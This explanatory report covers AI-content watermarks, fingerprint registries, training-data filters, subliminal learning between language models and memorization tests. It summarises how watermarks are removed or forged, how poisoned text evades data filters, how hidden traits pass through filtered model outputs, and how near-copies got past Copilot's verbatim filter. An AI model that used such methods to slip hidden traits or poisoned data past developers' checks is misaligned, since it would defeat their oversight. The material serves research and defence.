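This could help auditors check whether a company is still running the approved model version. Yao and Juarez trained a detector on one version alone and tested it on the other five. On average, it accepted 95.0 percent of genuine pictures and wrongly accepted 2.2 percent of pictures from the other versions, though some pairs of versions were much harder to distinguish than others. Nobody tried to fool the detector in this test, but a company that wanted to pass an audit with a cheaper model might.

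SPRINT's protection depends on keeping its 32 positions secret. When attackers knew 8 of them, removal succeeded only 1.20 percent of the time. This rose to 16.42 percent when they knew 16. When they knew all 32, removal succeeded 68.90 percent of the time and forgery succeeded 36.88 percent of the time.

The attackers also never got to submit altered pictures to the real detector and learn from its answers. Repeated queries defeat secret linear sketches, and although the theorems that prove this don't cover SPRINT, nobody has shown that it would withstand such an attack. Offering SPRINT on a public website would give attackers the access that the study ruled out. Yao and Juarez tested SPRINT only on faces and a short list of known generators, and they don't recommend it for tracing arbitrary pictures from the internet.

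### How a trained watermark works

A modern watermark uses two neural networks. The encoder hides a message, such as a string of bits, in a picture by changing the picture slightly. The decoder estimates the message from the marked picture alone. Developers usually train the two together. The training program distorts the marked picture, for example by compressing it, before passing it to the decoder. It adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes and the encoder's changes become less visible. These goals conflict, because a longer message or a mark that survives more distortion requires larger changes.

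Google's system, SynthID-Image, adds its mark after a picture is generated, so it works with any generator. It had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt. Google treats detecting the mark and reading its message as separate problems, since a damaged mark may still be detectable when its message is unreadable. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible label from its AI content while keeping the invisible mark (Bonk, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, 2026). When the label is removed, viewers depend on someone running the detector to identify the picture as AI-generated.

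In theory, a watermark with a long message is very unlikely to be detected by accident in an unmarked file. Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a 256-bit image watermark from Meta, and counted it as present when the decoder recovered at least 75 percent of the bits. If each bit decoded from an unmarked picture were an independent coin toss, about one picture in four quadrillion would reach that threshold. Some audio watermarks carry only 16 bits, and under the same assumption even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 65,536 tries.

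The bits that real decoders read from unmarked pictures aren't random, and the rate of false detections depends heavily on the rule for declaring a detection. TrustMark's decoder accepts any message that fits its error-correcting code, and in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, its different versions found a valid message in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of unmarked pictures. When the team checked for the specific message it expected, none of the 85 unmarked pictures passed. A service that looks up manifests can apply this stricter rule because it knows which messages it has issued.

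Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. A detector on a large platform would need a much lower rate, since at 0.1 percent it would wrongly flag 100,000 of every 100 million ordinary photographs. Even a few errors can be damaging if they affect important pictures. In October 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Some phone software applies AI touch-ups without telling the user, so the people who posted the images may have been mistaken. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the labels were wrong.

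### Removing and forging watermarks

Attackers can remove most invisible image watermarks. The winning entry in a 2024 competition removed a variety of them almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and other researchers have had similar success with audio, according to Young and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible, but say Google aims to make the main attacks on SynthID difficult and expensive. It can do this partly by keeping the decoder private and limiting how many images anyone can check.

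Forgers often need little material or access. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes a forgery that requires only one marked picture. *SemBind* (2026) considers attackers who can request pictures from a company's generator and know how the watermark works, but do not have the secret key or the model. Such attacks target watermarks that a company builds into the generation process, rather than ones it adds afterwards, as Google does.

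Such forgeries may be detectable. The forger has to use a substitute for the company's model, and *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) found that the mismatch between the two models distorts the forged mark in a consistent way, which a verifier can look for. This defence would weaken if the forger obtained a closer substitute or the model itself.

Making a watermark resist both removal and forgery is hard. Most detectors compare a single score with a threshold, so they have the same trade-off as fingerprints. Lowering the threshold catches more damaged marks but also accepts more forgeries. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* reports a fundamental trade-off between missed and false detections for watermarks that change a picture only subtly.

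Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, try to avoid the trade-off by using more than one number. Their watermark uses a secret key to steer the generator as it makes the picture. To check ownership, the verifier runs the process backwards with the key and examines how the result differs from the expected one. Removal and forgery shift this difference in opposite directions, so the verifier can tell them apart. The method identified ownership correctly 98.43 percent of the time on average across 12 attacks, 37 percentage points better than earlier watermarks. Liu and colleagues also prove that only the right key passes the check, but their proof assumes a generator that makes no prediction errors, which no real generator achieves.

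Some theorists argue that no watermark can be fully secure. Zhao and colleagues proved that attackers can use generative AI to remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. Their proof covers marks hidden in the pixels, which is one reason researchers such as Liu now tie the mark to what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly, in the subtitle of *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), that strong watermarking is impossible for generative models. Young and colleagues cite that paper for the narrower point that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark. Such theorems apply only to watermarks and attackers that fit their assumptions, and they don't show how much work removal will take. A watermark that a determined attacker can remove may still survive on most copies, because most people who share a picture don't try to remove it.

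### Tracing text

Text is harder to mark than pictures. Signed metadata works only in formats that can store it, such as PDF, and is lost when someone copies the text out of the file. A text watermark has to be built into the choice of words, and Young and colleagues note that these watermarks perform poorly on short passages.

Anthropic announced invisible watermarks for text from its Claude models in August 2026. Within days, developers offered tools to remove them, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Nobody could confirm that the tools worked, because Anthropic had not released its detector. Many only deleted metadata or hidden characters, which does not affect a watermark in the wording. Removing that kind of watermark would take substantial rewriting, and one developer admitted that this part of his tool did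 not work yet.

A company can also trace text without marking it, by storing everything its model writes and searching that store for matches. A search that compares embeddings instead of exact words may still find a paraphrased passage, since a paraphrase keeps the meaning. This is a fingerprint registry for text, and it has the same weaknesses as other fingerprint registries. Two people who summarise the same novel may write passages with nearly the same meaning, so a close match doesn't prove that a passage came from the model. False matches also become more common as the store grows. An attacker can evade the search by changing the meaning slightly, or by making the model's answer a small part of a longer text. The company also has to keep a record of what the model wrote for every user, which seriously reduces users' privacy.

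### What the EU now requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read and detect. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. An amendment postponed the duty until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues, so it now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach 3 percent of global revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

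The Act doesn't name a method or set a minimum success rate. A watermark that survives ordinary compression but not a deliberate attack might therefore comply, depending on what regulators accept as feasible. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarks and 18 percent used C2PA-type labels.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further. As Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, the law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. They say no current method meets that standard, because novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones. The law also requires companies to offer the public a tool for detecting their content. Attackers can use such a tool to check whether their altered pictures are still detected,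 so Young and colleagues recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone.

### Where the four conditions hold

Other tools share the weakness of learned fingerprints when they decide by how closely things match, when someone who gains from an error controls the input and has access to the tool, and when nothing independent checks the result. In provenance checks, the person who wants to deceive usually supplies the file and so controls the input.

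Signed metadata avoids the adversarial collisions that affect learned fingerprints because its cryptographic hash requires an exact match. It can still fail when keys are stolen, manifests are missing or signers omit information.

A fingerprint registry meets all four conditions if it accepts a near match as proof. Anyone can run PDQ, DINOv2 or ISCC, so a forger doesn't need to query the registry. If the registry also requires an exact hash, forged matches fail, but so do legitimate copies that a platform has recompressed.

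Watermark decoders measure how close the recovered bits are to an expected message, rather than comparing pictures with one another, and their networks respond smoothly to small changes. Whether an attack succeeds then depends mostly on the attacker's access to the decoder. A private decoder with limited queries is harder to attack than an open one, but laws that require public detectors push companies towards openness. SPRINT likewise blocks access only while its secret stays hidden and attackers can't learn from its responses.

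An independent check can expose a forgery by testing the claim attached to the file, for example by finding that the hash in its manifest doesn't match. Successful removal leaves no claim to test, so a file with no manifest, no watermark and no match in any registry could be a genuine photograph, the output of a generator that never marked its pictures, or a marked picture whose marks someone has removed.

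## Can filters that clean training data be fooled?

Filters for training data can be fooled, but many of their known failures happened without anyone trying to fool them. Filters that check images against lists of known illegal ones miss re-saved copies, and a model can pass on a preference to another model through lists of numbers that no filter would flag. There is less evidence on deliberate evasion. Researchers have measured how much hostile text gets through text filters, but for pictures the argument is based mostly on attacks on fingerprints built for other purposes.

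### What each filter decides

Developers train large models on billions of pictures and pages copied from the web, far more than people could check. They usually run several automatic filters, each making a different decision.

A hash filter removes an image if its hash matches one on a list of hashes of known illegal images. The hash may be exact, such as SHA-256 or the older MD5, or perceptual, such as PhotoDNA.

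A CLIP filter decides whether a picture and its caption belong together. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and drops every pair that scores below a threshold. It should drop a photograph of a bicycle captioned "chocolate cake", for example. The score measures only how well the caption fits the picture, so an illegal picture with an accurate caption passes easily.

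CLIP also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. It reads words inside pictures very well, and *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) points out that a picture containing the words of its own caption can get a very high score whatever else it shows. The paper's remedy is to mirror each picture before scoring it. CLIP's developers did not train it on mirrored pictures, so it reads reversed writing poorly but still recognises most objects.

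A near-duplicate filter computes an embedding for each item in a dataset, finds groups of items whose embeddings lie closer together than a threshold, and keeps one item from each group. Developers use these filters partly because models tend to memorize repeated items.

Finally, a topic filter scores each document for a subject such as biological weapons and removes those above a threshold. Quality filters also score documents but keep the high-scoring ones, such as pages that look educational.

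### The audit of LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION tried to keep illegal pictures out by using CLIP to compare them with a list of unwanted keywords. Hendrix (2023) interviewed David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that a model has not really learned to recognise.

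Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, audited the dataset with several methods. His team did not look at any of the pictures. They first sent Microsoft's PhotoDNA service the links to those that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and PhotoDNA fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, then checked the matches.

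The checking also protected the next step, in which the team used the confirmed pictures as starting points for a search through the dataset's embeddings. Thiel told Hendrix that a stray photograph of a toaster among those pictures would have spoiled the search. The search found hundreds of thousands of neighbours, which the team again checked with PhotoDNA. The team also used a classifier from the child safety group Thorn to find abuse images that were on no list, and its top results went to the Canadian Centre too. Lastly, the team compared the exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

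The audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Thiel called the count "a significant undercount" in his report, and his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. Hash matching can't find pictures that nobody has listed or that have gone offline, as about 30 percent of the links checked had. The classifier and the embedding search extended the audit beyond the lists, but if LAION's classifier had wrongly rated a picture safe, the audit would probably have found it only if it lay close to a confirmed one or had an exact match.

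LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the audit, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To clean it, LAION compared the dataset's exact hashes with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 more from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

A re-saved copy of a known abuse image has a different exact hash and would not have matched, so LAION's 2,236 matches are not a reliable upper bound on the links to images its partners knew of. LAION calls the number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. Its figures suggest that the missed copies matter, since the two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches. At least 1,089, nearly half, therefore came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Much of the difference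 probably arose because his audit had used PhotoDNA and a classifier, which can find altered copies and unlisted pictures.

LAION also removed about 65 million pictures that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious words in the caption. It set the threshold at 0.95 because nearly all the known abuse images scored higher. But Thiel had begun his search among high-scoring pictures, which partly explains that pattern. LAION concluded that current filters alone can't guarantee a clean dataset, and advised other developers to get hash lists from child protection organisations.

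### Rejecting harmless changes or accepting forged ones

LAION had exact hashes to compare only because of earlier research on a different danger. A dataset made of links can change after someone has checked it, because whoever controls a web address can put another picture there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten such datasets and estimated that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01 percent of one of them for $60. It advised publishers to include a SHA-256 hash with every link, so that anyone who downloads the pictures later can discard files whose hashes no longer match. Six of the ten datasets adopted the idea.

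This check catches any swapped file, but it also rejects harmless resized or re-saved copies. Carlini and colleagues measured how many pictures it would reject from a collection of 3.3 million from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have discarded 62 percent of the surviving pictures, most of them presumably harmless.

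A perceptual hash would keep many of those pictures. Carlini and colleagues argue that it would not stop an attacker, who could alter the replacement picture until its hash matched the original's. They infer this from earlier attacks on perceptual hashes and did not try it on a dataset. The inference looks sound. The attacker would need a second preimage, but Deryck and colleagues produced those for PhotoDNA almost every time. Unlike someone attacking a police database, the attacker would also have the target hashes, because the publisher has to release them along with the links.

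### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Most leading AI companies do at least basic safety filtering of their training text, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They disclose little about what they remove. In the fullest public test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce a model without the biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

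The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The second is a small neural network that clears the flagged documents it classifies as harmless. The word list flagged 8.42 percent of some 410 million documents. In tests, it caught 98 percent of the documents it was supposed to catch, but only 44 to 58 percent of those it flagged were on the target topic. Many of the others were ordinary biology papers, which use much of the same vocabulary. The strict version of the filter skips the second stage and deletes everything the list flags.

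O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the target topic, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent and the strictly filtered one 34.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the filter removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. On questions without answer options to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities and added less than 1 percent to the computation required.

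The filtered models also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text, over ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But they answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so the filter does little once a model can search the web. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the topic, helped when such passages were supplied, but nothing the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

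These results may overstate how well the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues drew its word list from a collection of research papers, and the benchmark's questions came from papers in the same collection. A filter built from the same sources as a test should do better on that test than on dangerous biology in general.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered out a broader range of material, with a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would again score 25 percent. The filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

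A filter's score on test documents can be a poor guide to how it will perform on a real dataset, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and tested six kinds of classifier on them. A large model with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms. A much smaller model trained on examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on everything, so the team used it to check only the documents the small one had flagged. This second check should have improved the filter, but a model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

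*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering reduces unwanted knowledge more in larger language models, based on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to limit the harm from documents that filters miss by training a model to concentrate knowledge of the unwanted topic in parameters the developer can remove. Image generators look harder to protect. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a generator trained on real pictures that had been filtered for safety still produced unsafe images for 23.1 percent of 10,000 prompts written to provoke them. Further training on entirely safe pictures made such generators less safe, perhaps because it made them more capable.

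### What people have got past the filters on purpose

In all of these tests of topic filtering, the attackers targeted the finished model, and nobody wrote documents to get past the filter. The closest evidence comes from studies of hostile text and quality filters.

Some opponents of AI publish text intended to spoil any model trained on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) put text from one such project, Poison Fountain, through three public recipes for turning web pages into training data. The recipes let through 0.1, 13.0 and 50.8 percent of it. A widely used classifier of educational quality rated the Poison Fountain text higher on average than ordinary web text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that restyling a document can raise its score on such a classifier enough for it to pass. Both results suggest that these classifiers respond more to how a page is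 written than to whether it is worth learning from.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated that 5.5 percent of text planted on web pages would survive a standard series of filters once a crawler had collected it. Even that small share may be enough for an attack, because posting text is cheap and Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that needed to control only 0.001 percent of a training set.

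*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) reports that images altered to influence an image generator kept nearly the same CLIP scores as the originals, so a CLIP filter would let them through. The attack didn't need a collision, because a CLIP filter checks only whether an image matches its caption.

Kazempourradi and colleagues altered copies of pictures to evade lookups in a registry that used the DINOv2 embedding. A near-duplicate filter that used the same embedding and a similar threshold should miss those copies too. A forged match could in principle make such a filter delete somebody else's picture as a duplicate. Both predictions are inferences from the registry experiments, and a filter that groups items differently or resizes them first might behave differently.

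### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one language model on text written by another, and they filter that text too. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass from one model to the other even when the filter has removed every trace of it from the content, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

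Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of the student's answers to questions about animals that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent under the model's standard opening instructions.

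The filter worked as intended here, but it had nothing to find, and nobody had forged anything. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost nothing. A stricter content filter would not help much, since the numbers have no meaningful content to filter.

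Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact. It largely disappeared when they changed the opening instructions between training and testing, and it vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of only a small add-on (LoRA). Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, consider it a general phenomenon and produced it with seven new kinds of task. They cite Cloud and colleagues, who proved that if student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The theorem does not establish how much of a trait survives thousands of ordinary steps, so it is compatible with the fragility Nief and colleagues observed.

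Egan and colleagues propose examining the student model instead of its training data. A developer trains copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compares how their parameters changed. The skills learned should vary between datasets, but a hidden trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time. In tests with animal preferences, the method found the trait without needing a description of it, and removing the trait barely reduced task performance. The method always returns some direction of parameter change, even if there is no trait, so the developer still has to amplify that change and check how the model behaves.

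The theorem also suggests the simpler precaution of not training a model on the output of another model built from the same base.

### What an outside contributor can know

CLIP filters, near-duplicate filters and learned classifiers all judge an item by its position in a space where similar items are close together. Unlike exact hashes and word lists, they therefore meet the first of the four conditions for sharing the weakness of learned fingerprints.

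Anyone who publishes on the web controls part of a filter's input, but only some publishers gain from the filter's errors. Propagandists and Poison Fountain's creators care whether models learn from what they publish, while people who upload abuse images have little reason to care whether an image generator learns from those images.

These filters are protected mostly by outsiders' limited access to them. An outside contributor may not know which filters a company uses, and may wait months for a new model before learning whether anything got through. That rules out attacks that depend on thousands of quick answers. Guessing is also unreliable, as the range from 0.1 to 50.8 percent for the same hostile text shows. The protection is much weaker for open datasets, whose publishers often release their filters, and for any company that uses a public model such as CLIP unchanged, because a contributor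 can test material privately before posting it.

Independent checks are rare and cover only one kind of error. The Canadian Centre's staff looked at pictures that had matched, but nobody could look at the billions that hadn't. Harmless items deleted by mistake also go unnoticed, but losing one picture in a billion does a developer little harm, so evasion is the more serious risk. Subliminal learning falls outside the four conditions because it requires neither a near match nor anyone who gains from it. A developer has to know which model produced the data to guard against it.

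## Can a similarity score show that a model has memorized its training data?

A very high similarity score is good evidence that a model has memorized something from its training data, as long as comparable items that it hasn't memorized score low. A low score proves much less, because models often reproduce a work with small changes, or only in response to certain prompts. The number of memorized items a study finds also depends heavily on the score threshold it uses, and researchers haven't shown that any score reliably matches what a court would decide.

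### How researchers test for memorization

A model has memorized an item if someone can reconstruct that item by examining the model. The usual test is extraction, in which researchers prompt the model and check whether its output reproduces the item. A long, distinctive passage that appears in the output but not in the prompt must be stored somewhere in the model. But when extraction fails, the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

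Image generators rarely reproduce every pixel exactly, so researchers have to measure how close two pictures are. The simplest measure is pixel distance, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures' colour values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG produces a copy about 0.02 from the original. Shifting the picture slightly to one side can produce a much larger distance, although it looks the same.

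Copy-detection embeddings tolerate more edits. The most common is SSCD, which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues built at Meta for content moderation and described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They used contrastive training, as Apple did for NeuralHash, and included altered pictures that combine several images. Researchers compare two SSCD embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, as CLIP filters do. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open collection of training pictures, used SSCD to catch flipped, heavily cropped and recoloured copies that a simpler perceptual hash can miss.

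For text, researchers commonly take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. A newer version measures the probability that it will do so, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90 percent, all 50 together have a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Even 0.1 percent is high for 50 tokens, because it requires an average of about 87 percent per token.

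### How many pictures did Stable Diffusion copy?

Two early studies of the same image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, reached very different counts of copied training pictures. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) generated one picture for each of 9,000 captions from the training data. About 170, or 1.88 percent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training picture. The true rate was probably higher, because the team could search only 12 million training pictures, less than 0.6 percent of the total. They also said that the threshold for calling a picture a copy is subjective.

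Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used pixel distance instead. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 pictures for each, or 175 million in all. At a threshold of 0.15, they found copies of 94 training pictures. They then inspected the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye and found 13 more near-copies that the threshold had missed. (The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.)

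That is about one copied picture for every 3,300 captions, against one for every 53 in the earlier study. Nasr and colleagues found a lower rate even though they had 500 tries per caption and chose pictures that models are especially likely to memorize. Their search favoured pictures that the generator produced repeatedly, so it would miss occasional copies. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each team accepted as a copy, because SSCD detects reused backgrounds and objects that pixel distance would miss.

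Even a very strict threshold can produce false matches. When Nasr and colleagues tested small generators trained on tiny images, a pixel threshold of 0.05 mostly flagged blue skies and green landscapes. One generated image was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy, because many other images of skies were about as close. Another was 0.07 from its nearest training image and was a copy, since almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. The team therefore compared each distance with the distances to other nearby training images, and found 1,280 copies.

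SSCD needs similar adjustments. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised the threshold from the 0.6 used in earlier work to 0.85 because embryo images all look much alike.

The way scores are summarised can also hide copying. Some studies report the 95th percentile, the score that 95 percent of outputs fall below. If 4 percent of a generator's outputs were perfect copies, the 95th percentile would not reveal them. Reporting the highest score avoids this problem, but *SolidMark* (2025) warns that a single unusual picture can then determine the result.

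### The same sofa under a different painting

Suppose an online shop photographs every art print above the same sofa, and a generator trained on those photographs produces a new painting above that sofa. SSCD may give the picture a high score against every photograph in the shop, so an auditor looking for one artist's work would wrongly conclude that the model had copied that work. If the generator instead redraws one of the paintings as a pencil sketch, with the same figures in the same poses, a person would recognise the painting. SSCD may still give the sketch a low score, because its makers designed it to recognise edited copies of a picture rather than new drawings of the same scene.

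The sofa is based on a real case. Somepalli and colleagues found that a phrase common in captions for wall art made Stable Diffusion produce the same sofa about 20 percent of the time. *MONET* also shows false SSCD matches between pictures made from a shared template.

In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) looked for such layouts using ordinary product descriptions and identified 67 reused layouts from 108 types of product. Some of the pictures showed real people who had modelled clothes for online shops, and others combined features from several sources, such as one person's tattoo with another's hair. An automatic test based on edges often missed copying that people could see. In a study with 56 source images, 70 volunteers broadly agreed with the researchers about which pictures contained copied elements. The researchers chose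 the examples, and they recruited the volunteers through personal contacts, so the study confirms that the copying is visible but doesn't show how common it is.

Somepalli and colleagues explain why one embedding for a whole picture handles such mixtures badly. Suppose a generated picture takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, unrelated one. Its embedding cannot be very close to the embeddings of both photographs, because those two should not be close to each other. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) tested partial copying by pasting pieces of one picture into another. When a quarter or half of the picture was copied, SSCD scores varied widely, so they were a poor guide to how much the two pictures shared.

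Whether the sofa counts as an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. The model memorized the photograph around the painting but did not copy the painting itself. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) found that this choice can change the result. Their test detected no memorization when they checked whether a later version of Stable Diffusion reproduced the particular picture associated with each prompt, but it detected memorization for 189 of 197 prompts when they checked for shared layouts.

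### What score would a picture get without memorization?

Majhi and Bagchi argue that most memorization tests lack a proper baseline. They studied 61 training pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had reproduced in earlier research. As controls, they used 300 training pictures that the model had not memorized. For every picture, they generated new ones from its prompts or caption, used SSCD to measure how similar each was to the original, and took the median similarity.

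They then calculated how unusual each of the 61 medians was among the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

If no control scores as high, p is 1/301. A standard statistical procedure then selects the pictures with the lowest p-values so that, on average, at most 5 percent of those selected are false discoveries. It selected 36 of the 61 pictures. The usual rule, which flags a picture if any generated version scores above 0.5, flagged 39. Only 30 pictures were on both lists.

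The tests disagree mostly because the median detects pictures that the model usually reproduces, while the usual rule also detects those it reproduces occasionally. When Majhi and Bagchi compared the highest score with the controls' highest scores, they detected about 46 pictures. They needed the controls to know that the 0.5 threshold worked fairly well here, since only one of 2,365 pictures generated from control captions exceeded it.

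A badly chosen baseline can suggest memorization where there is none. Majhi and Bagchi also tested whether generated pictures resembled their own original more than they resembled random pictures. This test produced 596 false discoveries among the 2,365 controls. A caption describes its picture, so anything generated from the caption tends to resemble that picture more than a random one, even without memorization.

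The choice of test also changes how well a remedy seems to work. The table shows how many of the 61 pictures each test detected after several published methods for reducing memorization were applied.

| Remedy | Flagged by the 0.5 rule | Detected by the median test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 36 |
| Random words added to the prompt | 22 | 11 |
| Random numbers added to the prompt | 22 | 10 |
| Adjusting the prompt's embedding | 21 | 0 |
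| Stronger adjustment of the embedding | 9 | 0 |
| Changing how the model attends to the prompt | 17 | 6 |

After the milder adjustment of the prompt's embedding, the median test no longer detected any memorized pictures, but 21 of the 61 pictures still produced at least one close match. A developer and a critic could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, each citing a true result. These results come from one benchmark, so the exact numbers may not apply to other models.

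### Blocking exact copies of text

Some developers try to prevent copying by blocking any output that exactly matches the training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter and tested it on open language models. In the experiments, the filter made the model choose another token whenever the next one would complete a ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the training data.

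The filter reduced copying considerably, but the models still reproduced some memorized passages with changes so small that a person would see the outputs as copies. The researchers also got near-copies past a filter in GitHub's Copilot, a commercial programming assistant. A company that measured only exact matches would have concluded that its filter had stopped the copying.

Even without a filter, tests for exact copies miss many memorized passages. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many when they also counted near-copies, using a standard measure of overlapping word sequences. They warned that their threshold for near-copies might both overcount and undercount, and doubted that a human judge would call every match a copy.

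Exact copies can be a tiny part of the risk that a model reproduces its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured the probability that a model produces a passage exactly or with a few edits. In one set of results, for OLMo 2 models and Wikipedia passages, the exact version accounted for a median of 0.03 percent of that probability.

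### Recovering whole books

The most detailed evidence on books comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 open models on 200 books by measuring how likely each model was to continue short passages word for word. Most models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some almost completely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced nearly the whole book, and the copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means an exact match.

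Averages hide such cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contained these books. The share of a single book that counts as memorized also depends on the threshold:

| Book | Share reproduced with at least 1% probability | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
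| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

*Harry Potter* is heavily memorized at any of these thresholds and *Sandman Slim* hardly at all, so the threshold matters most for books in between. Prompt length also matters. The researchers could recover about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

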